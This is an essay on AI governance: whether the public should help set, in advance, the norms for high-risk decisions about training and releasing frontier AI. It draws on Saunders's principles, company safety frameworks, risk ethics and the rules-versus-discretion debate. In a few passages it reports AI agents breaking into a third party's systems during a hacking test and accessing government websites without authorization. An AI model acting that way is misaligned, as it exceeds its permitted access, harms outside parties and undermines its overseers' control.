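# Principles Written in Advance for High-Risk AI Decisions

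## What does it mean to settle a high-risk AI decision in advance?

A small number of people, most of them in AI companies and some in governments, decide whether to train, release or hold back the most capable AI systems. A bad choice could do grave harm to everyone else, though they have no part in making it. One proposal for giving the public some influence is to write down, before a particular choice comes up, what they value, how much risk they would accept and what procedure they expect.

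In late 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tried to write down some of its choices in advance in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. This is an example of a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Typically, the company names dangerous abilities to test for, sorts them into levels, and promises stronger safeguards as a model reaches higher levels.

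In his August 2024 essay *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders recounts a discussion about a draft OpenAI policy on AI risks. Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI, on teams preparing for AI systems more capable than the people who supervise them. The draft covered cyberattacks, persuasion, AI systems acting autonomously and out of control, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its top level, "Critical", was for systems that could endanger humanity as a whole. One example was a model that could do AI research with no human help, because it might set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Saunders was disturbed that the first draft didn't settle whether OpenAI would release a system that it knew to be at this level. A senior executive asked him, roughly, whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to deploy one.

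The question is reasonable. A model that can find flaws in everybody's software can also help people repair them, and a company that believes a less careful rival is close behind might argue that releasing first is safer. But for Saunders, it also raised the question of whether he would want OpenAI to release systems that endangered the world whenever OpenAI thought this was right.

Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release systems at the "High" or "Critical" level unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made that commitment, and Saunders gives it some credit. He remained uneasy because the chief executive was still the main judge of whether a system was safe enough and could override the Safety Advisory Group. Nobody had made clear what part outsiders would play, if any, and Saunders eventually resigned.

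This is one man's recollection, and he wrote it after losing trust in the company's leadership. But the question has since come up in practice. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it judged Astra's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". One could read this as the 2023 commitment being applied, with safeguards reducing the risk, or as the situation the executive had asked Saunders to imagine.

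### Saunders's proposal

Most people will never be in the room when a company makes such a choice. Saunders's suggestion is that they can still develop norms and principles beforehand, "so that people in the room can know what other people want". He worked out a set of his own by picturing himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. This physicist joins to keep Hitler from having the bomb first, and then watches his own side drop it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Saunders wanted rules that would have served such a person even if he was biased, misinformed or deliberately manipulated. He came up with eight, in substance these:

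1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow.
2. Impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about the race.
5. Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try alternatives to racing.
7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
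8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

The list doesn't quite match the proposal. The proposal is addressed to the public, but several of the principles are advice to insiders. The eighth makes little sense for anyone else, because it gives Saunders's default for an employee who sees the warning signs, which is to leave. The list is therefore best read as one person's draft of what outsiders might ask for. Saunders presents it that way himself and says it could be improved.

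### Which decisions, and whose

Saunders calls a decision high-risk if there are reasonable arguments that one of the options carries some risk of disaster, up to human extinction. Nobody needs to have measured the probability. His example is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some of the project's scientists had worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. Their calculations strongly indicated that it wouldn't, and Saunders thinks he could have accepted the test on overwhelming evidence. A reader replied under the essay that Enrico Fermi and others were still re-checking the calculations on the day of the test, which suggests they weren't fully satisfied. On either account, the test was a high-risk decision. Such a decision needs unusual care, but it may still be right to go ahead.

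Holding back can also be a high-risk decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that declining to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI's close rival, so he has an interest in the answer, but anyone who finds the argument reasonable has to count a long pause as a high-risk decision. Saunders, by contrast, fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting when a failure would be unrecoverable.

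The decision-makers are the people with the power to make the choice, such as executives, board members, and officials. The absent stakeholders are all those who bear the consequences but take no part in the decision. They have grounds for complaint even before a catastrophe, because the decision-makers are engaged in risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm whether or not the harm occurs. Some people fit neither description well, such as Saunders, who was present at the discussion and spoke up but had no power to settle it.

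The choices at issue go well beyond the release of a product:

- Training a stronger model. Harm can begin before any customer has access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into a third party's systems while taking a test of hacking skill, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company describes work on safeguards for every stage of training.
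- Releasing the model, to everyone or to a chosen few. OpenAI at first planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers.
- Using the model to build its successor. Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models helped to supervise in a significant way, according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, where models build better models without human guidance.
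- Continuing a race. For Saunders, a company is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for other people, on the grounds that the world is better off if it wins than if a rival does.
- Handing authority to AI systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that some Anthropic employees have come to expect humanity to hand over authority, safely, to systems far more intelligent than people. Amodei has rejected the idea that humans should surrender free will to AI, and has disputed the reporting behind the story.

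Release is the only item on this list that outsiders normally see. A company can do everything else in private, so a norm that covered only release would miss a lot.

Companies are making choices of this sort now. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorization. A week later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 30 November Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how far its behavior matches what its developers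 intend) and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. No incident had forced the delay. According to Amodei, it happened because Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard. Anthropic was using discretion, the freedom to judge each case when it arises, and an outsider who read its policies that summer would have had trouble predicting the delay.

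Saunders expects companies to face a series of these decisions, "each time rolling the dice" on whether the new system has become dangerous. Amodei dislikes the image of dice because he thinks the risks have no fixed probability and depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The two men disagree less than it seems, since Saunders means that a developer doesn't know what the finished system can do, and Amodei means that the odds aren't set beforehand. If Amodei is right, it matters even more how people make those choices and by what rules.

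### Four kinds of decision norm

A decision norm is a statement, written in advance, of the values, limits or procedure that should govern a kind of decision. People who call for "principles" or "red lines" often mean quite different things, four of which are worth distinguishing.

Statements of values are the most common. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* opens with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment and ensure that people remain in control". Altman (2026) had earlier set out a vision of widespread flourishing in *Our principles*. Statements like these establish what counts as a reason for a decision, but they seldom settle a case. In the sentence after the one quoted, OpenAI gives its core belief as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it, so two executives could share the belief completely and still vote differently on a release.

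A limit rules something out under stated conditions. Anthropic now has a small limit of this kind. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Other limits are thresholds. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, usually a probability and a severity, above which an action is ruled out or needs extra safeguards. A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it. A model meets OpenAI's Critical capability threshold for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

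An exit condition is a circumstance, named in advance, in which a developer will stop or slow down. Saunders wants companies racing to develop AI to write down their exit conditions, and suggests including a lead so large that there is no need to go faster. Amodei has offered a looser condition, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it had been met. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

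A limit can fail because it is too vague or too small. OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be unfair, since a limit could rise with people's ability to oversee the systems and still stop a company on a given day. But someone would have to set the limit for that day, and OpenAI's phrase leaves open who. Anthropic's 14-day wait is at least specific, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that it is far too short. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations of models to become truly dangerous, an assumption he calls optimistic,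 waiting 14 days for each would add up to only twelve weeks.

A procedure sets out the steps that decision-makers must take and leaves the result open. The model Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it internally. OpenAI's late-November proposal contains a more general procedure that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Its effect would depend heavily on what counts as "sufficient" and who decides. Saunders wants independent reviewers to check any case that a company makes for imposing a risk.

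Rules about authority state who may decide and who may overrule them. The arrangement that troubled Saunders in 2023, which placed an advisory group under a chief executive who could ignore it, was one such rule. People can agree on a limit and still disagree about authority. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asks why the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, given that Amodei's own company is winning the race. A longer waiting period would not answer his objection, which is about legitimacy. A decision or rule is legitimate when those affected have good reason to accept it even if they disagree with it.

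### Informing and binding

Any of these norms can carry more or less force. Some only tell decision-makers what other people want and leave them free to do otherwise. Others bind decision-makers by removing options or penalizing them. People make a precommitment when they deliberately bind themselves or someone else in advance.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with no power over any laboratory, has published a norm that informs decision-makers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out the group's view that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible while the United States tries hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development should resume only if the negotiations fail and China's leadership seems set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. An executive who reads this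 knows quite precisely what the group wants and when it would change its mind, but she is free to ignore the recommendation.

On its own, Saunders's proposal has no more force than that, but it may still be useful. He says he was glad he had written out his principles before reading Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, because he could then see clearly where the two conflicted. He supported the bill because he knew of no law that would hinder a company from releasing a Critical system. Even SB 1047 would have left that decision to the company, though it would have required information about risk assessments and protected employees who raised concerns. California's governor vetoed the bill the following month.

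Company frameworks fall somewhere in between, because staff have to follow them but the company can change them. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as Astra neared the Critical threshold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The length of a waiting period can also depend on whether it is binding. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait voluntarily, as an experiment it can drop at any time, while Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, a contrast that Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, takes from a Reuters report. Competition probably explains much of the gap. Amodei calls even a six-week delay very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that waits alone loses time to American rivals that a law would also delay.

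## Why should people outside the room have a say?

A company that decides whether and how long to wait before training or releasing a model also decides how much danger other people will live with. That alone doesn't show that it owes them a say, because almost everyone exposes strangers to some risk every day without asking, and most people think this is fine. Philosophers have tried to work out when imposing such risks is acceptable, mostly with cars, factories and vaccines in mind.

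### Consent and fair exchange

Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that society would come to a standstill if everyone could veto any risk that others impose on them. You could forbid a stranger to drive in your town, since her driving slightly raises your chance of dying in an accident, and she could forbid you to heat your house with coal, because the fumes are bad for her lungs.

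The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with the obvious repair, which is to ignore risks below some small probability. In the usual theory of rights, stealing even a penny from someone violates his rights. Since the theory has no minimum size for harms that are certain, it is hard to see how it could provide a minimum probability for harms that are only possible.

The opposite policy ignores consent and accepts a risk if its total expected benefit exceeds its total expected harm. Risk analysts usually work this way. Hansson objects that a large enough gain for some people would then justify any danger to others. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbors to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Releasing the gas would kill ten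 people on average, so under this policy the manager should send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him. Under the same policy, an AI executive who sincerely expected enormous benefits could risk anyone's life and would have no reason to ask for their consent.

Hansson looks for a rule between these extremes. He starts from a right not to have other people put you at risk, and asks what can override it. A greater benefit for somebody else is not enough. But if the risk must bring you a greater benefit, traffic is forbidden again, because a stranger's driving does nothing for you. Hansson's solution is reciprocity. You accept the risk from her driving, she accepts the risk from yours, and both of you are better off. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. You might live beside a factory whose product you never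 buy, while one of its customers lives beside a factory that supplies you.

Hansson added a condition because of another case, a society in which the upper class lives in safety while the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone gains something, yet the arrangement is plainly unjust. In Hansson's final version, a risk to someone is acceptable only if it is part of an "equitable" arrangement for sharing risks that leaves her better off and gives her a fair share of the gains.

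We can apply this test to AI by considering a farmer who never uses it and whose work it barely changes. If an AI disaster kills everyone, she loses as much as any executive does. In return, she may get somewhat better medicine one day. That might make the arrangement worth it to her, and Amodei's point that a halt would deprive humanity of AI's benefits applies to her too. But she would still be close to the position of Hansson's lower class, with a full share of the danger and a small share of the benefits. She also has little to trade. A driver who endangers you has to accept the risk from your driving, but the farmer can't train a frontier model and expose OpenAI to its risks.

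Under Hansson's rule, a developer has to justify exposing this particular farmer to the risk, not just show that the risk is small beside the total benefit. The rule doesn't condemn AI development outright, and a developer could come closer to meeting it by spreading the benefits more widely as well as by reducing the danger. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and leaves "equitable" to be specified. The rule doesn't strictly require anyone to consult the farmer, but it would be hard to know what counts as an advantage to her without asking.

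### Chances beforehand or harm afterwards

Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also requires that principles be justifiable to each person. It holds that a principle is right if nobody could reasonably reject it. People can object only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann no matter how many people would get headaches, because none of them has a complaint as strong as hers.

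It is less clear what someone can complain about when the harm is only a possibility. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, takes the ex ante view, judging each person's complaint by her chances beforehand. On the rival ex post view, the complaint depends on the harm someone ends up suffering.

Frick's main example, as Rüger retells it, is a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyzes one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralyzed leg 8, the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child beforehand and the paralyzing one 8, so a parent who cared only about her own child would choose the riskier one. The ex post view favors the paralyzing vaccine,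 because some child is practically certain to die from the riskier one, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralyzed leg.

On Frick's view, we can tell every family after the riskier vaccine, even the bereaved ones, that the choice was in their child's interest when it was made. Rüger finds this very seductive, but he rejects the view because of another case. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, then on both views you should protect her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if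 he shoots at the rest. On Frick's view, you should then sacrifice whoever is in the weak box to spare the others a fairly minor injury. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference, and I think most readers will be puzzled too.

Companies seldom know in advance who an AI system would harm, so the opaque boxes are the closer parallel. On Frick's view, a developer could justify imposing a small risk on everyone by showing that it was a good bet for each person, including the farmer. But Frick would excuse the developer for not knowing who was most exposed only if finding out would be too burdensome. On the ex post view, a good bet isn't enough to justify the risk to the people it harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* also argues that Frick's view can't account for the compensation that victims of useful but risky practices should receive.

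### One shared disaster

If each of the world's roughly 8 billion people faces an independent one-in-a-million chance of death, as with accidents involving a product that everyone uses, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be within a few hundred of that. If there is instead a single one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies together, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but almost certainly nobody will die, and otherwise everybody will.

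Counting expected deaths gives no reason to think the shared risk is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk lists this as a common criticism of the method, which leaves no room for special caution about large disasters if every death counts equally. Frick's view can't separate the two cases either, because each person's chances are the same in both. The ex post view may even favor the shared risk, because Rüger's preferred version takes account of how likely it is that there will be victims, and independent risks on this scale are practically certain to produce some.

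Two options can have the same expected number of deaths but different expected harm. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* describes a remote village with two doctors, Ann and Bob. In one option, exactly one of them dies. In the other, a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but if both die, the village has no doctor. Human extinction is the extreme version of this. After 8,000 separate accidents, the survivors can look after the bereaved, ban the product and learn from the mistake, but after extinction nobody is left to do any of this.

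Hansson also points out that minimizing expected deaths is a sensible policy for seat belts because there are so many road accidents that luck evens out, and the policy saves about as many lives as predicted. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a nuclear war or a disaster that ends human life, because there wouldn't be enough of these events for luck to even out.

The reason that would matter most, if it is sound, concerns the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Philosophers disagree about whether it counts at all. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020) that a contractualist may object to the pain, death and psychological trauma that extinction would bring to existing people, but not to the absence of future ones. Beard and Kaczmarek explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020) that Finneron-Burns, Frick and Scanlon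 all hold that nobody has an interest in being brought into existence. Finneron-Burns and Frick still think extinction would be wrong for other reasons.

Concern for equality favors the opposite choice. If both doctors die, they at least share the same fate, and a disaster that kills everyone singles nobody out. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed more generally that trying to avoid catastrophes can conflict with trying to spread risk evenly. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, most people given such choices leaned toward avoiding catastrophe, though other studies suggest the opposite.

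The village case seems enough to settle the matter without any view about the unborn. Even Frick, who would save one trapped miner rather than make a mine safer for a hundred others, concedes that a large enough loss of life calls for principles from outside contractualism. Someone might happily accept a one-in-a-million risk to her own life, as people do when they travel, and still object to the same risk for her children, her country and everyone else at once. AI developers therefore can't infer that people would accept a shared risk from their willingness to take a personal one. The people exposed may well also disagree about how large a shared risk could ever be acceptable.

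### Who counts as affected?

Democratic theory offers a more direct argument for giving outsiders a say. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) sets out the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The idea goes back to Roman law. Fung and Gray illustrate it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Texas doesn't care, and the countries that lose out have no vote there, so they send spies and eventually soldiers.

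In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin thinks there was once a decent reason for normally limiting votes to people within a border. People who live near one another tend to have frequent, deep and predictable dealings over a wide range of matters, so it made sense for them to decide things together. But nearness mattered only as a proxy for those dealings, and governments and businesses now affect distant strangers all the time. Goodin would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them.

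Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle should cover people whose interests a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. Restricting it to actual effects is circular, since nobody knows who is affected until the decision has been made, and the decision depends on who takes part. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* concludes that Goodin's wide reading, which includes everyone who might be affected, is the only coherent one, and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries. The political scientist Robert Dahl, to whom many trace the modern principle, saw the problem early. He recalled a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections.

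A risk of human extinction, though, affects everyone alive, so the boundary among living people is easy to draw. Future people are harder to include because they can't vote or answer a survey, and their existence may depend on the decision. *Defining the demos* argues that only agents, who can act and choose, can have a vote, and that democracies should protect everyone else by limiting what voters may do, much as the law stops individuals from injuring others. A written limit on extinction risk could protect future people in the same way, without anyone claiming to know how they would vote.

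The principle doesn't show that the world should have voted on the release of GPT-6 Astra. Dahl and Goodin apply it to governments. Several other writers extend it to companies, but that takes a further argument. Goodin also says that it determines who should vote on matters that call for a vote, but not which matters those are. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence, such as speaking in a public debate, or rules that require decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. A public statement of what people will accept is a modest request compared with a worldwide vote.

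### When one optimist is enough

Apart from what decision-makers owe outsiders, we have reason to distrust decisions that a single company makes alone, even if its leaders want only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning agents, any of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may well be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

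An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that five companies could each release a model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each company studies the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases the model. With ten companies, that chance rises to 65%. In practice, the companies see much of the same evidence and would tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the effect.

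Bostrom and his coauthors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages acting alone. If three of the five companies had to agree before anyone released the model, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1%. Requiring all five to agree would be safer, but it would bring back the vetoes that made consent unworkable. If release were beneficial and each company had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, at least one would block it 41% of the time. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action in general.

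This argument supports outside involvement only up to a point, because the five companies could avoid much of the curse by consulting one another. That would work well if their mistakes were independent, but if they all stood to make money from release, they would tend to err in the same direction, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. People outside the industry also have biases, but mostly different ones from the companies'.

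### Expertise, secrecy and speed

People outside the room can have a view on how much risk they will bear without being able to estimate that risk. This answers the usual objection to involving them, that they don't understand the technology. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should in principle set the tolerable level of risk through democratically legitimate processes, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for catastrophic failures in aircraft. The paper found that AI developers were setting it themselves, implicitly, through their choice of safeguards, and in a way that most outsiders couldn't interpret.

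Even the estimates aren't purely a matter for experts. Hansson describes checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it isn't loaded, until somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. How much evidence is enough depends on what is at stake, and the person facing the revolver has a fair claim to help decide. Hansson also notes that experts sometimes make mistakes, and that for everyone else the chance of such a mistake may be a large part of the danger. Saunders worries that people who have spent years building something and making it safe find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong.

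Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a company can't publish a new way of attacking power stations in order to consult the public about it. Saunders accepts that the risk of leaks can be a reason to consult fewer people, but only if there is a specific threat, based on active intelligence. He notes that the Manhattan Project hid its existence and purpose from most of Congress. He also suggests asking people about a range of hypothetical situations before any of them is possible, which needn't reveal what a laboratory has built. The answers will be less precise than answers about a real model, but people don't need to know how a system can break into most critical infrastructure to say whether, and on what conditions, they would want a company to release it.

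Some decisions can't wait for outside consultation. When AI agents break out of a test and into someone else's computers, the staff should stop them at once. But companies plan training and release well ahead. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework weeks before it released Astra, and Anthropic has since put off a major training run by a month or more. A company in a close race may feel that it can't spare even that long. In that case, the race is the reason there is no time to consult, and outsiders might want a say in whether to race at all.

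## Why write the rules before the decision arises?

A company that has no time to consult outsiders in the week before a release could have consulted them a year earlier, though everyone knew less then. It is usually better to wait for the facts before deciding, so anyone who decides early needs some reason to think that their later judgment will be worse, or that an early promise will do some good that a later decision can't.

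### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears, and they keep him there until the ship has passed, whatever he orders. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Ulysses knows he is too weak to listen and sail on, as a perfectly rational man could, so he gets the same result indirectly.

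In Elster's account, Ulysses makes one decision now so that he is more likely to make another one later. He makes it while it is still easy, since letting someone tie him up in calm water takes less willpower than ignoring the song. He also changes something outside his own mind. Elster didn't count a mere resolution, because people who have broken their resolutions before have little reason to trust the next one. A smoker who goes for a long walk in the mountains without cigarettes has bound herself. One who tells her friends that she is quitting has at least ensured that she will face some sarcasm if she fails. In *Ulysses Revisited*, a later treatment of the subject, Elster also lists delay as a method, alongside removing an option and making it less attractive. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a delay of this kind.

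Many writers have described constitutions as ropes with which a nation ties itself down. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes an early version from the philosopher Spinoza, who thought that a king's ministers obey him by refusing any order that breaks the fundamental laws, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him. Elster had come close to this view in 1979 but withdrew it in the 2000 book for two reasons. First, constitutions may bind other people, such as later governments, rather than those who write them. A person has a part that plans ahead and can restrain the rest, but "society has neither an ego nor an id", and no group has a special claim to speak for the whole. Second, constitutions may not bind anyone, because there is usually nothing outside a society to enforce them. Elster (2006), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, contrasts constitutions with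 a savings scheme in which you can't withdraw your money before Christmas. He allows that a legislature writing the ground rules for future legislatures can bind "itself" in a loose sense.

Outsiders who write rules for an AI laboratory are binding other people, so Elster's correction applies to them and the story of Ulysses mostly doesn't. The crew could justify tying Ulysses up by reminding him that he had asked for it, but outsiders can't say this to an executive who never asked for their rules, and they shouldn't expect her to thank them afterwards. They have to argue instead that she is exposing them to a risk and owes them a justification. A company that writes its own framework is more like Elster's legislature. Its leaders bind their successors as well as themselves, and they can also rewrite the text.

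Elster's other worry is less serious for a company than for a nation. *Parchment and Politics* asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses, when a constitution depends on the support of the powerful people it is meant to restrain. A company, however, has courts and regulators outside it. Rules written by outsiders are less clearly an expression of the company's own will, but with a government enforcing them, they could restrain the company more reliably than rules it writes for itself.

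### When good judgment isn't enough

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would cloud his judgment. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that binding yourself in advance can lead to better results even if your judgment stays clear.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome for society is that nobody builds there, but once there are houses, the government's best choice is to protect them with costly dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Its choice is right given the situation, but everyone ends up worse off than under a simple ban on building. Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best today (no houses and no dams) requires the government to leave any houses people do build unprotected. The government won't want to do that tomorrow,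 even if nobody's aims have changed and nothing unexpected has happened.

The mathematics comes down to one missing term. Let S stand for how well things turn out, π₂ for the policy that the government will choose later, and x₁ for what people do before then. A government that waits treats x₁ as fixed and picks the π₂ that does the most good from that point on. A government that commits itself beforehand also takes account of

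(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (dS/dx₁)

which is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier behavior, multiplied by the effect of that behavior on the outcome. Waiting is as good as committing only if this product is zero, for example because nobody looks ahead.

Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expect, so policymakers have a reason to push inflation above expectations. People come to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

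AI companies also look ahead. Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to train a model with dangerous abilities before good safeguards exist. Once a company has trained one and rivals are a few months behind, the government's least bad option may be to allow a release with whatever safeguards are available. A company that expects this has little reason to wait. The equivalent of the building ban would be a rule that applied before training, when the company still had something to gain by complying.

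Committing to rules in advance can also protect developers. Once something useful has been invented, it would be most efficient to let everybody copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less, so governments promise patents. Similarly, a company has more reason to spend heavily on safeguards if it knows which ones will earn it permission to release its system and that officials can't ask for something different at the end.

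The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* recounts two older, less flattering arguments for limiting policymakers' discretion. One is that policymakers have imperfect information, and the other is that they are tempted to create inflation because the government profits from it. Similar arguments apply to a company that stands to make money from a model it doesn't fully understand. Kydland and Prescott rely on neither argument. They say the reason policymakers should lack discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil", which may be easier for an executive to accept.

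The argument works only if other people believe the rule will hold. A ban would not have kept people off the flood plain if they knew the government would lift it on request. Likewise, a safety framework that a company can rewrite in a month won't do much to change what its investors and rivals expect.

### Precise rules and open standards

A speed limit is a rule, and a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or some other judge decides the content of a standard afterwards. The distinction doesn't depend on how complicated the law is, since a rule can be one line long or fill a book.

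Rules generally take more effort to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because everyone who wants to act has to guess what they require, and a judge then has to decide. If a good rule takes 100 days of expert work and each use of a standard takes five extra days, the rule takes less work overall once there are more than 20 cases. Considering effort alone, this favors standards for AI, since a company makes few decisions as large as the release of GPT-6 Astra.

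But Kaplow also argues that if people can easily find out what a rule requires of them, they are more likely to act as lawmakers intended than under a standard that a court interprets later. This matters a great deal when the harm could be enormous, because a court that interprets a standard after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it. OpenAI's test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is a standard, and in Astra's case the company that wanted to release the model also decided what those words required.

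Anthropic's 14-day wait is a rule that anyone with access to the company's records could check. Lawyers would call it overinclusive, because a harmless model has to wait the full 14 days, and underinclusive, because a dangerous model no longer has to wait after that. A policy can get some of the benefits of both rules and standards by using a rule for when a review must take place and who carries it out, and a standard for what the reviewers should look for.

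### Ten releases

A made-up example shows when a crude rule does better than case-by-case judgment. Suppose a company will consider ten releases, eight good ones worth +1 each and two bad ones worth −10 each. A cautious rule blocks both bad releases but also two good ones. A decision-maker with full discretion never blocks a good release but sometimes talks herself into approving a bad one.

| Policy | Good releases | Bad releases, on average | Total |
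|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 8 | 2 | −12 |
| Release nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious rule | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Discretion, missing no bad cases | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Discretion, missing 10% of bad cases | 8 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Discretion, missing 25% of bad cases | 8 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Discretion, missing 50% of bad cases | 8 | 1 | −2 |

A decision-maker who uses discretion and approves every good release scores 8, minus 10 for each of the two bad releases she lets through. If she misses each bad release with probability p, she averages 8 − 20p, which is less than the rule's 6 once p exceeds 10%. So if she catches 90% of bad releases, she only ties with a rule that wrongly blocks a quarter of the good ones.

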